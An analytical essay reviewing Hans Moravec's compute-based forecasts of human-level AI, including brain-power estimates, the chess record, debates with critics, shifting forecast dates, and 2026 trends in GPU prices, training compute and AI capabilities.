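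Moravec's evidence for the first step came mostly from machine perception. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow complex gray patches, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built rules at 10 MIPS, but beyond 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based human-equivalent power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do some of the same work. By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

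100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

The second step is much less secure than the first. In the discussion that Hanson joined, Sandberg objected that the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and could have much more computing power than a thin sheet like the retina. His own rough count of signals between groups of neurons gave 10 billion MIPS. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of volume gives a lower estimate than Moravec's, between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He granted that the retina might be atypical in either direction.

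These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000. If computing power doubles every year, a difference that large shifts the forecast date by only about 13 years.

### Chess as the test case

Chess programs avoided the stall because IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored them at various times from 1960 on. The programs' rating rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Over the same period, the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is about 23 doublings, so the rating rose some 80 points per doubling.

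Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. This is 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was 1/30 efficient at chess, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. An efficiency of 1/3,000 would imply a brain a hundred times as powerful as he estimated, so the agreement adds little support to his estimate.

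The chess record is good evidence that fast machines help, but chess has exact rules and suits a program that searches through moves. Chess software also improved. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared the effects of hardware and software in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021). He estimated that modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing, and that modern hardware would have done so with far less than a thousandth. But he thought software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not make good use of the extra speed.

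### Ideas, knowledge and money

McCarthy's view that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence conflicts with the first step. If the right program could have run on a PDP-10, the lack of faster machines does not explain why none were intelligent. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second.

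Nobody knows the minimum computing power a mind requires. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, is confident that someone who understood thinking well enough could build a mind that uses less computing than the brain. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. McCarthy was therefore right that ideas can substitute for speed, but that does not mean they could have made up for a hundred-million-fold shortfall.

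Hanson questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had all improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not have helped with those. Moravec answered that intuition needs terabytes of knowledge as well as speed. When Hanson asked whether that knowledge would also accumulate as hardware improved, Moravec conceded that a sudden large increase in computing power would expose other bottlenecks. He still thought computing power determined the rate of progress at the time. Language models have since strengthened his position, because they acquire much of their knowledge by processing existing text, so more computing can partly make up for a lack of knowledge.

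Włodzisław Duch, a computational intelligence researcher at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, thought a program's structure mattered as well as its speed. He recalled that the "5th generation" AI project had emphasized how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, and "not much came out of it". Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than ours, while AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that computing power is necessary, which Duch had already accepted. To find the right structure, Moravec relied on trial and error, which had worked for evolution.

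David Villa, another commenter, challenged the assumption that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Villa suggested that someone might pay for one to prove that human-level AI was possible, or because a slightly larger machine might go on to improve itself. Moravec replied that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions and that nobody with that much money saw enough need for it. He was happy to work "patiently towards AI around 2020" instead of campaigning for a crash program that might save a few years.

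### How the dates moved

In a 2004 review of his predictions, Moravec described how they had changed. The table adds the dates from Moravec (1978), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, and his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

| Forecast made | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
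| 1978 | A million times a PDP-10 | Processors costing $1 million | Late 1980s |
| End of the 1970s | Not given | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |
| 2004 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

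Moravec's early dates slipped mainly because he came to expect less spending on AI. He first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, but by the mid-1980s he doubted that anyone would pay even for an AI supercomputer, so he began to forecast when a cheap machine would be fast enough. The freeze thus affected his dates as well as his defense of them, because after decades of tight budgets he assumed that AI would stay on inexpensive computers.

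From 1988 on, Moravec's forecast date for a personal computer to match the human brain barely changed. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold when he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes, but faster growth in computing power per dollar offset the increase.

The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. Computers would reach that level in about 2016 if each doubling took 12 months, in 2024 if it took 18, and in 2033 if it took 24. The 500 MIPS figure describes the computers that AI researchers used, which did not necessarily cost $1,000. In the web preview of his book, Moravec put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. Starting from there would add two or three doublings.

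### Whether Moravec predicted 2010

Yudkowsky's essay is an invented dialogue that opens with Moravec announcing in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky objects that Moravec could extrapolate only how much computing would be available, while the date also depends on how fast knowledge of intelligence grows and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge.

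In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument by 1998, after watching ten more years pass. Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought the likely source was a sentence in *Mind Children* that gives the two 1988 dates in the table. He read the book as predicting transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, passed on a reference to a heading on page 68, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028.

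Christiano has the stronger argument here. The earlier date was for a $10 million machine, and Moravec did not expect AI researchers to get one. The hardware came early. By Moravec's 2004 review, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second. But Yudkowsky's broader objection holds regardless of the date, since a reliable hardware curve cannot show when someone will find the right program.

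### What $1,000 buys in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has been much more accurate for graphics chips than for ordinary processors. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle, would reach 320,000 MIPS. These assumptions are generous for a $1,000 computer, but they give only about 1/300 of human-equivalent power. Instructions that handle several numbers at once would narrow the gap but not close it.

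Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card can do about 56 trillion ordinary 32-bit arithmetic operations per second. Its list price was $999, but it sold for $2,000 in October 2026 (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). A month later, the lowest price of the week was $1,799 (Kampman, 2026, *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*). At that price, $1,000 buys about 31 trillion operations per second, a third of Moravec's figure. With the shorter numbers that AI programs often use, the card is several times faster and exceeds his figure. An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, but the forecast is about right for this kind of chip.

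Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had anticipated the difference in 1998. He pointed out that Moravec assumed a general-purpose computer, and that a machine with added specialized chips might get there sooner. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a strong example, but thought such advantages might be "fleeting".

Computing power per dollar can fall in the short run. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. The longer trend is still upward for the chips that AI companies buy. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that their performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years.

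### Spending per program since 2010

Moravec wrote in 1998 that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable", and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. Instead, companies began to spend very large sums on single programs.

The computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of the increase to spending. The largest training run of 2010 in its list took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, nine billion times as many. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds that training computation grows fivefold a year, while training costs grow 3.5-fold. Computation per dollar therefore grows about 43% a year, close to the growth Epoch AI measured for AI chips. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for more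 than three quarters of the growth in these models' training computation.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put the cost of hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. Poleg writes in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run cost under $1 million a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions now. These figures count only the share of the hardware's life that a run uses up. The whole computer costs more, so spending per program in Moravec's sense has risen even further above the few thousand dollars that a personal computer cost in the 1990s. Companies' computing budgets are larger still, though they cover many programs and the computing that customers use. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

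During the freeze, laboratories used better hardware to buy cheaper machines, whereas AI companies now use it to run larger computations and also spend more money. Researchers who test finished models also run larger computations as hardware and models improve, though on a smaller scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but the cost of running the tests stayed level or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

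Villa was therefore closer to the truth than Moravec about who would pay, though Moravec allowed that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers much more computing. Moravec's own paper also contains a reason to expect such spending. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when people are plentiful, but he also wrote that a program needs to learn only once, perhaps on a supercomputer with 1,000 times a robot's power, before its makers copy it into any number of robots. Copying spreads the cost of training over every user, which makes an expensive training computer much easier to justify.

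Moravec underestimated how much computation training would take. At 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the human brain's power, a computer would need almost 160,000 years to perform the operations used to train Grok 4. That is over 5,000 times as many operations as a brain would perform in its first thirty years by his estimate. A computer of that power may be enough to run a capable program, but current methods need far more computation to produce one.

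### What AI can do now

In a part of his essay called "The Compute Theory of Everything", Albanie applies Moravec's explanation to the present. In early 2021, after he had spent months designing specialized vision programs at Oxford, a simpler system trained with much more computation outperformed them. By late 2025, he wrote, engineers who had publicly doubted language models were using them at work every day. The evaluation group METR rates a model by the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best result rose from about 5 minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025.

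Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models running on consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year. This progress fits Moravec's first step well, but better methods and more data arrived along with the extra computation, so the trend doesn't show how much hardware contributed.

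Robots are a harder test. Moravec told Duch that he expected them to match a lizard's perception and movement by 2010. In 2004 the firm Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles, and he still rated their onboard computers at about the brainpower of a guppy. Robot programs have since used much less computation than language models. The largest training run for a robotics model in Epoch AI's list, which goes up to September 2025, is OpenVLA's. It used 1.1 × 10²³ operations, about 4,500 times fewer than Grok 4's. If performance depends on the computing power available to each program, robots should be well behind language models. Moravec expected a similar order. He put locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the last human skills that machines would match, but he put social interaction there too.
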